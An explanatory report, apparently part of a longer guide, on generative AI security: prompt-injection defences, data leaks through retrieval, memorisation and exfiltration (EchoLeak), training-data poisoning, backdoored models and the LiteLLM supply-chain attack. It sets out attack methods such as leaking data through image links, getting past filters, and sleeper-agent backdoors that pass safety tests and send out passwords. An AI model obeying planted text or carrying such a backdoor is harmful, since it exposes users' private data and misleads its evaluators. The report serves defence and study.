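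Trajectory Labs also reported that none of its 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models running auto mode. But the same attacks worked only 0.09% of the time against Anthropic's latest models without safeguards, so auto mode had almost no successful attacks to prevent. The test is more informative about OpenAI's equivalent filter, which cut the attack success rate for GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. OpenAI has since updated that filter.

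Two findings suggest that such figures can greatly understate how often attacks succeed. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke 12 published defences by adapting their attacks to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original evaluations of the majority had reported success rates near zero. In *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, Heaton (2026) reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger succeeded against auto mode in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of runs, after the commissioned test had found a success rate of 0.00%.

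Heaton, a technology consultant, thinks that both auto mode figures can be accurate. A fixed set of scenarios measures resistance to attacks that people have already thought of, whereas Rehberger designed his attack later, for that product. Simon Willison (2026), the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, added a correction after a reader pointed out that the model had never obeyed a planted instruction. Rehberger's attack was therefore not strictly a classic prompt injection and does not contradict the commissioned score, though the distinction would matter little to a victim.

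Anthropic argues that auto mode's two layers fail independently. If they did, and each missed one attack in ten, only one attack in a hundred would get past both. But an attacker who can practise against the finished product will search for texts that both layers miss, and the one-in-a-hundred estimate then no longer holds.

Filters have drawbacks even when nobody attacks. A detector that discards a whole suspicious email also discards any information Maria needed from it. Auto mode adds some computation to every tool call, and at Gusto, which uses it, about 10% of sessions include at least one blocked action. Some of those blocks will have been correct, but Anthropic does not say how many. The firm also has to check that the filters are included. VentureBeat points out that Opus 4.8 comes without them when a company builds its own software that connects directly to the model, as Maria's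 firm might. The relevant rate for the firm's browser agent would then be 31.5%.

### Keeping strangers' text away from the plan

Defence through system design starts from the assumption that the model will sometimes obey planted text. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published the best-known example, CaMeL, in 2025. David C counts it among the first major publications on mitigating prompt injection through design.

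CaMeL uses two models and an interpreter, which is conventional software. When Maria asks for her summary, the first model receives her request but none of her email. It writes a short piece of code to fetch the new messages, have each one summarised and show Maria the results. The second model reads the messages and writes the summaries, but it has no tools. The interpreter runs the code and records where every piece of data came from. Before each tool call, it checks fixed rules, such as one that forbids sending the contents of a private file to an address found in a stranger's email.

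The advertisement can't make this assistant mark the deadline message as read. The code contains no such step, and the only model that reads the advertisement can't add one. This protection is much stronger than a low attack success rate because it doesn't depend on how clever the planted text is. It resembles the parameterised queries that protect databases from SQL injection, but it protects only the plan, and the model that reads the advertisement is as easy to fool as before.

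So the attacker can still corrupt what the second model writes. If that model summarised the whole inbox at once, the advertisement could make it omit the deadline without breaking any rule. Summarising each message separately confines the damage to the summary of the advertisement, but then the assistant can't compare messages or put the most urgent one first.

On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an undefended system. It lowers performance most on tasks where the plan depends on what the assistant reads. If Maria says, "Do whatever the site manager asks for in his email", no model can write the steps without seeing the email. Someone also has to write the rules, and if they are too strict, the software will keep stopping to ask Maria for permission.

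Later designs make the same trade-off in different ways. Some of CaMeL's researchers later described several architectures for different uses. In the strictest, the model only picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results, which would suit an assistant that opens the right form but not one that summarises email. Microsoft's FIDES labels information by how trustworthy and how secret it is, and uses the labels to decide which actions the information may influence. Microsoft also uses hardened system prompts, a detector, and a technique for marking untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

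A firm that can't rebuild its assistant can still decide which abilities to combine. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", which Willison reviewed in 2025, is a rule of thumb that limits an agent without human supervision to at most two of the following in any one session: exposure to untrusted content, access to private data or sensitive systems, and the power to change things or communicate with the outside. It is slightly wider than the "lethal trifecta", which concerns data theft.

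The difference matters to Maria, whose assistant reads both strangers' messages and her private mail. Removing its ability to send anything would break the trifecta and stop a thief from getting her contracts, but the assistant could still mark the deadline message as read. Under Meta's rule, it would lose that ability too. The firm could give her a second assistant that files and sends messages but never opens mail from outside. Maria would then have to pass information from one to the other herself and watch for strangers' emails forwarded by colleagues.

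### Limiting what a fooled assistant can do

According to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, Anthropic replied to Rehberger's report that auto mode is a best-effort classifier and not a security guarantee. Anthropic considers the real boundary to be operating-system isolation combined with control over network connections. Security engineers relied on such limits long before language models existed, and the limits work whether or not anyone notices the attack.

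Least privilege means giving a system only the access that its present task needs. David C likes a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An advertiser has no right to alter Maria's mailbox, so an assistant reading his advertisement shouldn't be able to alter it either. The firm could give the assistant read-only access for the morning summary. The model might still produce the call to mark the message as read, but the mail program would reject it.

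In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Nandy (2026) tested this kind of limit in a system of six cooperating agents. Despite instructions in the system prompt, 67% of the agents overstepped their permitted role in at least one way. Restricting each agent to the tools its role required eliminated one type of attack, in which an intruder uses one agent to reach another's more powerful tools. Adding signed messages between agents, cleaning of inputs and outputs, and a monitor for unusual traffic cut the overall success rate of attacks from 31.2% to 4.2%. These figures come from a single system, but it makes sense that removing tools stopped every attack that needed them, while the checks on content let some attacks through.

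Isolation limits what an agent can reach if it runs something harmful. Rehberger advises running unattended coding agents in a sandbox (a sealed-off environment), restricting their network connections, monitoring them, and keeping passwords and personal files out of reach. Willison endorses this advice. An email assistant can't be sealed off as tightly because it needs access to the mailbox. The firm could still stop it from opening web pages and let it send messages only to approved addresses, but then it couldn't help answer new customers.

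Many products ask the user to confirm important actions. For example, OpenAI's browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas asks before it completes a purchase or sends an email. This is a strong defence in principle, because the user knows what they wanted and the attacker can't click the button for them. But people stop reading the requests. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97% of permission requests.

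Most of those requests were probably harmless, so Anthropic also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks. Once in each session, it replaced a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

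The testers were not working on their own projects, and people may take more care when their own files are at stake. The dangerous commands were also not prompt injections. But these limitations probably don't explain a gap as large as that between 13.6% and 89%. Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve every few steps, but points out that it would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

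People do pay attention to some requests for approval. Claude Code users reject 39% of the whole plans it presents, against 3% of individual requests. Maria would probably approve a request to update 14 messages without thinking. She would be more likely to look closely at a single question about a payment, or at a list of everything the assistant proposes to do. She can also make her own requests more specific. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) recommends this because telling an agent to review the inbox and take whatever action is needed makes it easier for hidden text to steer it. It also suggests keeping the agent logged out of websites unless a task requires an account.

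Logging prevents nothing at first, but it may be the only way for the firm to discover what happened. David C recommends recording the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls, especially failed calls, because an attacker usually has to refine an attack and the early attempts leave traces. If Maria's assistant had read-only access, the log would show the refused call beside the advertisement that prompted it. Somebody has to read the log, though, and it becomes another copy of everyone's private mail that the firm must protect.

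### Can anyone solve the problem?

In December 2025 two organisations said that prompt injection might be permanent. David C, writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued that language models don't separate instructions from data, and that training, marking and detection all try to impose that separation. He concluded that organisations should plan for a remaining risk, and that a system which can't tolerate it may not be a good use for a language model. Two weeks later OpenAI called prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to scams against people. OpenAI was more hopeful about reducing it, and expected constant testing and repair to make attacks harder and more expensive.

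In June 2026, OWASP researcher Ariel Fogel still described prompt injection as an "unresolved problem" in generative AI, according to *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026).

Anthropic's test results support a more optimistic view. In its browser tests without safeguards, attackers succeeded 50.7% of the time against Sonnet 4.6, 31.5% against Opus 4.8 and 3.70% against Opus 5. With safeguards, the rate for Opus 4.8 was 0.5% in May 2026 and 0.08% after the later switch to auto mode, and the rate for Opus 5 was zero. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* says the zero rate holds only with auto mode on. Some Anthropic staff went further than that title. One told Willison that the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack", and another wrote that the announcement of auto mode's results should have been titled "defeating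 the lethal trifecta".

Willison would like to believe it but wants more independent confirmation. The trend is also less steady than it looks from the Opus and Sonnet models alone, and resistance can evidently fall between versions. In the browser test without safeguards, Mythos Preview had an attack success rate of 5.9%, while the later Mythos 5 had 29.7%.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. David C wants a guarantee like the one parameterised queries give, which good test results cannot provide. The optimists are asking how often attacks succeed, and that rate has fallen substantially since 2025. Attacks need not stay common just because there is no guarantee against them. Offices have never eliminated fraud by letter or telephone, but they cope by limiting who can sign a cheque.

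CaMeL complicates the argument a little because it guarantees limits on actions even though the model is as easy to confuse as before. For tasks that fit its restrictions, a deployer can rule out the worst outcomes before anyone fixes language models. The dispute therefore matters most for general assistants, which people value because they can read anything and act on it.

David C notes that SQL injection attacks did not peak until around 2010, more than a decade after they were first described, because few websites had used the known fix. He worries that companies will now connect language models to most of their applications just as carelessly. Better evidence on the optimists' claim could come from open contests in which attackers choose their own methods and keep trying for months to break finished products. Anthropic has paid outsiders to attack earlier models, but its bounty for Opus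 4.8 lasted only a week, according to VentureBeat, and the company was still setting up the one for Opus 5 when it published that model's results.

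## How does data leak from generative AI systems?

Data leakage means information reaching someone who is not entitled to it. An attacker might cause it by planting instructions in an email that get Maria's assistant to send him her firm's contracts, but leaks often happen without an attacker. One of Maria's colleagues could paste a contract into a chatbot the firm hasn't approved. The firm's own assistant could give an apprentice the payroll file, or a model could repeat somebody's phone number from its training data. The data leaves from a different place in each case, so a safeguard against one kind of leak may do nothing to stop another.

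### Staff who use unapproved tools

Suppose an estimator at the firm wants to shorten a bid for a building contract.

1. He pastes the bid into a free chatbot, using an account he opened with his personal email address.
2. The chatbot's provider receives the text on its servers, returns a shorter version and stores the conversation.
3. The terms he accepted when he opened the account determine how long the provider keeps the text, who can read it and whether it may become training data.
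4. The firm has no agreement with the provider and probably no record that the bid ever left.

Data can leak when staff paste it into AI tools their employer hasn't approved, a practice security companies call "shadow AI". An unapproved AI meeting recorder can also leak data without anyone pasting it, as happened at a hospital in Ontario.

Most of the 2026 figures on shadow AI come from companies that sell protection against it. Netskope, a cloud security company, counted an average of 223 incidents a month per organisation in which users sent sensitive data to AI applications, according to ITPro's *Generative AI data violations more than doubled last year*. The figure reached 2,100 in the top quarter of organisations. Personal, financial, health and other regulated data made up 54% of the incidents. Netskope also found that 47% of generative AI users used personal accounts at least some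 of the time. Akamai, which also sells security services, found that nearly half of workplace AI interactions go through personal accounts.

Verizon, a telecommunications company with a security business, found that 45% of employees regularly use AI tools on work devices, up from 15% a year earlier. An article by Nasstar, which sells IT services, reports this figure under the headline *Shadow AI triples in a year*. The headline implies that these employees use unapproved tools, but the figure is for AI tools in general.

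Netskope counts breaches of an organisation's own rules as incidents, so a firm with stricter rules will record more incidents for the same behaviour. An incident also does not mean that a stranger read the data. The figures are better evidence that the behaviour is widespread than of how much harm it does.

To limit leaks, a firm can give staff an approved tool under a contract that restricts how long the provider keeps the firm's text and forbids training on it. The contract covers only company accounts, so it does not apply when staff use the free version of the same tool, which may look just like the paid one. In a survey of 2,000 people by BlackFog (2026), which sells software against data theft, 34% admitted using free versions of tools that their company had approved.

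Approved tools also have to meet employees' needs. *Lurking in the shadows*, in the Journal of Accountancy, describes a survey in which 52% of employees said their employer provided approved tools, but only 33% said those tools fully met their needs. Three quarters of those who used unapproved tools admitted sharing possibly sensitive information with them, and 57% said their direct managers knew about the use. A written ban will probably achieve little where managers already tolerate unapproved tools. Software that blocks uploads helps, but Akamai points out that older systems inspect only files and so miss text that is copied and pasted.

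Redaction removes or replaces sensitive details before the text leaves the firm. A program on the firm's own computers could change the client's name to "Client A", send the altered bid to the chatbot and restore the name in the answer. Redaction works best for details with a fixed format, such as card numbers. It is less reliable for names, and even with the name removed, a description of the only hospital under construction in a small town still identifies the client. Nor can the firm redact a sensitive detail that the chatbot needs, such as the price when the estimator wants advice on it.

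### Retrieval that ignores permissions

An AI assistant that a firm has approved can leak data to the firm's own staff. The firm makes its documents searchable by running an indexing program that copies every file, splits the text into passages and stores them in a database. The program needs an account that can open every file.

1. An apprentice asks the assistant what site managers earn.
2. The search returns the passages closest in meaning to his question. One comes from the payroll file, which he has no permission to open.
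3. The software places the passage in the context.
4. The model answers his question correctly, with the salaries.

The payroll file had the right permissions, but the database did not preserve them. The firm could instruct the model to keep salaries private, but the model may not always follow that instruction, so keeping the passage out of the context is safer.

Permission-aware retrieval does this by storing, with each passage, a record of who may read the original. The database checks the apprentice's identity and returns only passages he could have opened himself. *Protection Is Not One Event*, a 2026 survey of research on retrieval systems, describes a test in which enforcing permissions inside the database cut leakage between customers from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries. That is a difference of only about two queries, so the better reason to trust the method is that the model cannot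 repeat a passage it never received.

Some developers avoid the work of labelling documents by having a language model decide which ones suit a user's role. *ARBITER* (2025) reports 85% accuracy for a system of this kind on made-up roles, but its developers accept that it is not yet good enough to deploy. *Protection Is Not One Event* also cites a confidentiality filter that caught only 74.35% of the cases it should have when users left project names out of their questions.

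A strict check still depends on correct permissions. If someone shared the payroll file with the whole firm by mistake years ago, the check will let the apprentice see it. He might never have found the file on his own, but the assistant can find it in seconds.

Checks at retrieval also can't protect documents that the firm has used for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new material. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) proposes letting people use a fine-tuned model only if they are allowed to read every document used to train it. Under that rule, hardly anyone could use a model fine-tuned on both payroll and client files. The firm would do better to leave restricted files out of fine-tuning and use retrieval for them instead.

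Some users are allowed to see only part of a record. A hospital receptionist, for example, may need a patient's phone number but not the diagnosis. *Permit* (2026) describes a method that changes a model's answers according to the user's permission level. In a single example, the model was asked for a patient's personal details. It gave only a general statement at the lowest level and could disclose more at higher levels. In its wider tests, *Permit* counts a leak only when an answer contains text matching a forbidden field, so a paraphrased diagnosis could go uncounted.

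### Models that repeat their training data

During training, software adjusts a model's parameters to make the next token in the training text more probable. The model can predict most ordinary sentences from general patterns, but it can learn to predict a particular person's phone number only by storing the number in some form. Larger models have more capacity to store such details. Earlier research cited in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that the amount of text people could extract rose consistently with both model size and how often the text was repeated in the training data.

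*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes memorisation from extraction. A model has memorised a passage if training on it makes the model give that passage an unusually high probability. Extraction means getting the model to reproduce the passage.

The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a model gives each of 50 tokens a probability of 0.99, it will produce the full passage about 61% of the time, but at 0.9 per token, only about 0.5% of the time. In tests of Llama 3.1 70B on books, Cooper and colleagues could identify memorised passages with probabilities as low as 10^−27. Nobody could realistically obtain a passage that unlikely by prompting the model repeatedly.

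Researchers can also easily mistake a correct prediction for memorized text. Cooper and colleagues tested OLMo 2 32B on ten-token endings of Wikipedia passages. The model reproduced 7.54% of the endings in its training data, but also 1.84% of comparable endings outside that data, so roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions at that length were predictable text.

Longer passages are much stronger evidence of memorisation. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) found that, for some books, Llama 3 models had memorised ten times as much as the researchers' worst-case estimate. The researchers could reconstruct a whole book from one short opening.

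Commercial models have safeguards meant to prevent this. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four of these models in August and September 2025. The table gives their best results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Cost of the main run | Jailbreak needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | $119.97 | Yes |
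| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | $2.44 | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | $8.16 | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | $1.37 | Yes |

The settings differed between models, so the table cannot be used to rank them. Most attempts on the other books recovered 10% or less. The researchers also tried a novel published after the models were trained and, as expected, could not extract it. All four models are now old, and these results do not establish how much text their successors would reveal.

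Famous books are close to a worst case for memorization because copies and quotations of them are widespread online, whereas a patient's phone number may appear only once. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would complete email addresses and phone numbers in 32 languages. Nearly all the successes came when the prompt already contained most of the answer, for example a fax number that differed from the phone number by one or two digits. Without such hints, the models almost never succeeded.

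Luo and colleagues conclude that earlier studies exaggerated the danger, but the largest model they tested had 13 billion parameters. Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, tested models with up to 671 billion. They tested whether the models could recall the email addresses of employees of Enron, a collapsed energy company whose employees' messages are public. They discarded addresses that followed a standard pattern based on the person's name. DeepSeek-V3.1 recalled 31 of the remaining 200 when given several attempts at each.

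The researchers then trained the model further on ordinary factual questions containing no personal data, and it recalled 74. It never produced any of 100 invented addresses, so it was not just guessing more often. It also refused requests as often as before, so checking refusals would have missed the change. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on harmless material should therefore test again for personal data. But the study covers only one widely copied collection of emails, so rarer personal details may be much harder to recover.

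Even a small model can reveal addresses without anyone naming a target. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) reports that 5,000 replies from GPT-J-6B, an older open model, contained an average of 374 different addresses from the Enron emails the model was trained on.

Developers can reduce memorisation by removing duplicates from the training data (deduplication). This weakens the effect of repetition, but searching for exact matches misses reworded copies, and a large model may still memorise text that appears only a few times. Developers can also block outputs that match training text exactly. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) cites an experiment in which such a filter stopped every exact copy but let slightly altered ones through.

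Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect the result of training. Let *M* be the training procedure, and let *D* and *D*′ be any two datasets that differ by one record. The procedure is differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible results,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^*ε* × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + *δ*.

A smaller *ε* gives stronger protection, and *δ* is a small allowance for cases where the main limit fails. Developers usually provide this protection by capping how much each record can change the model's parameters and adding random noise to the changes.

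Suppose *δ* is zero, and a model trained without a patient's record would still have a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing her phone number by luck. If *ε* is 1, adding her record can raise the chance to at most 2.7 in 10,000, because e is about 2.7. If *ε* is 8, the limit is about 2,981 in 10,000, or 30%, which is a weak guarantee. Repetition weakens the guarantee in the same way. If her number appears in eight records and *ε* is 1, the limit is again 30%.

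More noise protects data better but makes the model less accurate. Luo and colleagues cite an earlier study in which personal data still leaked from models after developers had used differential privacy or removed identifying details from the training text. Developers can also apply differential privacy to retrieval, although *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that privacy controls on retrieval often make the system slower or less useful. Noise wouldn't suit the firm's payroll file, because an accountant with permission to read it needs the exact salaries.

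### Agents that send data out

An attacker who plants instructions in text that an agent reads still needs a way to receive the data. Microsoft (2025) describes several ways to do this. A web address can carry extra text, such as a line from a contract, which the website's operator receives with each request for the address. If the model includes such an address in its answer as a link, clicking it sends the data. If the address belongs to an image, the user's browser may load it without a click. An agent with tools might also post the data publicly.

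EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, combined access to private data, text from an outsider and a way to send data out. Researchers at Aim Security found it in January 2025. Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's office programs, could search an employee's emails, OneDrive and SharePoint files and Teams conversations, according to United Nations University's *The Silent Threat Lurking in Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

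*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes an attack on Microsoft's Copilot that began with an email to an employee, which anyone could send. Copilot could retrieve the email when the employee later asked about something else. Microsoft's filter for planted instructions missed it, and Copilot put private information into the address of an image in its answer. The employee's program then requested the image automatically. Microsoft had a filter to remove outside links and a rule to block images from unapproved sites, but the researchers got past both. An approved Microsoft service passed the request, which contained the private information, to an outside site.

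*New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Microsoft tried to fix the Copilot flaw in April but found further problems in May. It completed the repair on its own servers that month, so customers had to do nothing, and the flaw became public on 11 June. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used it against customers. Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss considered five months a very long time for such a repair, which was delayed partly because Microsoft had to work out which teams should handle a new kind of problem.

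Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft now removes embedded images and some kinds of links from incoming outside messages, which blocks a route for data to leave. Microsoft also reportedly lets organisations stop Copilot from using outside messages in some situations. This blocks a route for attacks to enter, but it also prevents Copilot from helping an employee answer a client's email.

Microsoft rated EchoLeak's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Both agreed that an attacker could exploit it without an account or any click by the victim. Willison saw it as an extended version of attacks that researchers had already demonstrated in about a dozen products.

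Reddy and Gujral expect strict limits on images and outgoing requests to stop a leak like EchoLeak even if the model obeys the planted text. They did not test this, but the reasoning is sound as long as the limits have no gaps. In EchoLeak, data could get out through one approved service. The limits must also cover every place from which requests can leave. Researchers found a related flaw, ShadowLeak, in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent. If a user had connected the agent to Gmail, it could send inbox data out from OpenAI's servers, where a firm's controls on its own computers would not apply and its monitoring might not detect the leak. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August 2025, and there is no public evidence of victims.

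Microsoft also lets organisations label sensitive files so that Copilot can't summarise them. This protects the files even if an injection succeeds, but someone has to label them correctly. Copilot in Outlook can draft an email, but the user must send it, a safeguard that works only if the user reads the draft first.

In June 2026 Microsoft disclosed another Copilot flaw that could reveal information, though this time the user had to take some action. *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) rates the flaw critical and reports that Microsoft had already fixed it, with no known exploitation. Microsoft released too little detail for outsiders to tell whether the changes it made after EchoLeak should have prevented this flaw.

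## Can training data, models or add-ons be tampered with?

Maria's firm built very little of its assistant. Another company trained the model, mostly on text from the public web. Strangers wrote the software packages that connect the model to the firm's files, and subcontractors add documents to those files every week. Someone who alters any of these parts can change what the assistant does without sending Maria a message.

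### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning means planting material in training or retrieval data to change what a system does. To poison training data, an attacker has to get text into the collection a developer trains on, for example by publishing it on websites that the developer's software will copy. The attacker does not need access to the developer's computers, but the attack has no effect until the developer has trained and released a model, which could take a year or more.

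Attackers often try to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the context contains a particular trigger, such as a rare phrase. If the same kind of text always follows the phrase in the training data, the model learns to produce that kind of text after it. Ordinary tests are unlikely to contain the phrase, so the model passes them.

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%, which is an enormous amount of text for a large model. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

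The researchers chose a harmless target behaviour, in which the model writes gibberish after a trigger phrase and behaves normally otherwise. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double the amount of clean text. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times, making 72 models.

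A hundred poisoned documents were not enough for an attack on any model, but 250 worked at every size. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and only 0.00016% of the largest's. Success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training data. The same was true of a second behaviour, switching from English to German, and of poisoned fine-tuning data. In one fine-tuning test, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

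A developer therefore can't rely on a bigger training set to dilute poisoned data. But gibberish is an easy behaviour to plant, and Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found it harder to make models write insecure code or ignore their safety training. The largest model in the study was also small by commercial standards. Most importantly, the researchers did not test whether the backdoor would survive post-training, when developers use selected data to turn a model into a safe, useful assistant. Further training on clean text did slowly weaken the language-switching backdoor.

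Two later studies tested whether the effects of poisoning survive further training, with opposite results. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, trained models to prefer one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. Poisoning 0.1% of the training text shifted the preferences of their largest model (1.3 billion parameters) by 19 percentage points, but only 2.6 points remained after post-training on clean data. In their smallest model, 7.4 points of an 18.6-point shift remained, so in this study post-training removed more of the effect from larger models.

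Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a backdoor that makes a model produce a command letting an attacker run software on the user's computer. They poisoned 0.1% of the training text, then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent. With the more effective of two kinds of trigger, and 32 attempts at each request, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, produced the command at least once for 92.7% of requests. The rate was 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest, so here the backdoor was stronger in larger models. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests.

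The two groups planted different behaviours and used different post-training, so neither trend can safely be extended to models hundreds of times larger. Hu and colleagues' result shows that clean post-training can't be relied on to remove a harmful backdoor. It doesn't show that 250 documents are enough to plant one, because their 0.1% amounted to roughly half a million documents. In a single run with 2,500 documents and the less effective trigger, the model produced the command for only 1.4% of requests, compared with 20.0% for the same trigger at the full amount.

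An attacker also has to get documents past the developer's filters, which Anthropic considers a bigger obstacle than writing enough of them. Graf and colleagues estimated how often comments posted on web pages would get through, using simulated comments to avoid harming real sites. They found comments on 3.4% of pages in a large public web archive. About 72% of the planted comments survived when software extracted the text from the page, and 5.5% of those survived the quality filters used for one open model. Multiplying these rates gives a success rate of about 0.13% per page, so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 randomly chosen pages to get 250 comments into the training data. Automated posting could reach that many pages, although many sites may block it.

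Developers can make poisoning harder by keeping provenance records, which show where each piece of text came from. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, and comparing copies of a page from different dates. These measures also discard useful text. And if a few hundred poisoned documents are enough for an attack to work, a filter that catches 99% of poisoned documents may still fail against an attacker who plants a hundred times as many.

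### Models with a hidden trigger

An attacker can download an open-weight model, fine-tune it to add a backdoor and publish the result under an attractive name, without having to get past anyone's filters. The deployer sees no effect until the backdoor's trigger appears, and the attacker may be able to choose when that happens.

In the best-known example, from 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave helpfully in tests but harmfully when the context gave a particular year. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) calls such models especially dangerous because they pass standard safety evaluations. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent that does its normal work but also sends out passwords when the system date is in 2026, so a firm that tested it in December 2025 would have found nothing wrong. As in the 250-document study, the absolute number of poisoned examples determined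 whether the agent learned the backdoor. But when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the agent began to misbehave without the trigger, which would make it easier to catch.

Testers can't find a trigger by trying every phrase, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^15 phrases of just three tokens. In February 2026, Microsoft (2026) released research on a scanner that narrows the search, even if the tester doesn't know what the backdoor does. As The Hacker News (2026) explains, the scanner extracts text the model has memorised, which may include poisoned examples, and picks out suspicious fragments. It then checks whether each fragment produces the unusual output and internal activity typical of a backdoor, and ranks the likeliest triggers.

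The scanner needs access to the model itself, so a firm that rents a commercial model over the internet can't use the scanner and has to trust the developer's tests. A scan may also fail to find the actual trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried another method on a model with a known trigger. The method produced phrases that resembled the trigger, but none of them set off the behaviour. Those phrases would be a useful warning to an expert who investigated further, but a tester who only tried the phrases would have passed the model.

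Hu and colleagues think it is more practical to check what an agent does. Whatever the trigger, the agent eventually has to issue a command, and a sandbox or a restricted list of tools can block that command. These limits protect less against a model that only gives advice, because a person carries out the harmful action.

### False documents in a retrieval store

Poisoning a document store takes less effort and works sooner. Suppose a subcontractor who can upload files to the building firm's shared folder adds a data sheet with a false drying time for concrete. Once the indexing program has copied the sheet, the assistant may give that time to the next site manager who asks. It can keep repeating the error until someone removes the sheet.

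The subcontractor could carry out this attack by adding a false document and leaving the genuine data sheet unchanged. *Divide and Doubt* (2026) tested attacks that only added passages to two Wikipedia collections, one of about 2.7 million passages and the other of 5.2 million. *ToxicRAG* (2026) planted one document for each question and found that it could influence the answer even when other documents ranked higher in the search results. The tests covered 100 questions per dataset and used models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. Larger models may be harder to mislead.

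Unlike an indirect injection, the data sheet contains no instructions, so a filter that looks for planted commands won't catch it. The model is working as intended when it repeats what the document says, so someone has to notice that the claim is false. Some defences compare retrieved passages or screen them before the model answers, but each covers only part of the problem. *RAGuard* (2026), for example, is designed for passages that make false claims and doesn't cover attacks that flood the store with irrelevant documents so that the right one is never retrieved.

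The firm has an advantage over a model developer because it can control who adds documents. It could let subcontractors upload to a separate folder and have an engineer approve each file before indexing. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* lists provenance controls among the defences. If the store records who supplied each passage, the firm can favour its own engineers' files and, after an attack, remove everything from one source. The record is less useful if the attacker has stolen an engineer's password.

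### The LiteLLM compromise

Software packages are a more familiar target. LiteLLM is a package that lets programs connect to hundreds of language models through one interface, and many agent frameworks depend on it. Programmers usually install it from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public library of code, where it is installed 15 to 20 million times a week.

The attack began with Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers ran on their own code and that attackers had already compromised. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, explain in *Security Townhall Updates* that LiteLLM's build system downloaded the scanner without specifying a version. The system ran every step in one shared environment, which also contained the long-lived passwords for publishing new releases. Dholakia and Jaff believe the attackers obtained those passwords through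 the scanner.

On 24 March 2026, the attackers used the stolen access to upload two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, directly to PyPI. The public source code stayed clean, so anyone reviewing it would not have found the malware. The malware collected passwords, cloud access keys and other secrets and sent them out. According to FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack*, version 1.82.8 could do this during installation, before anyone used the package. It also had a bug that made it start endless copies of itself, which drew attention to the attack.

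Accounts differ on how long the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says about 40 minutes. FutureSearch, whose staff reported the malware, says 46 minutes and counted 46,996 downloads in that time. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads, and an alert from NHS Digital (2026) says the versions were quarantined almost three hours after the first upload.

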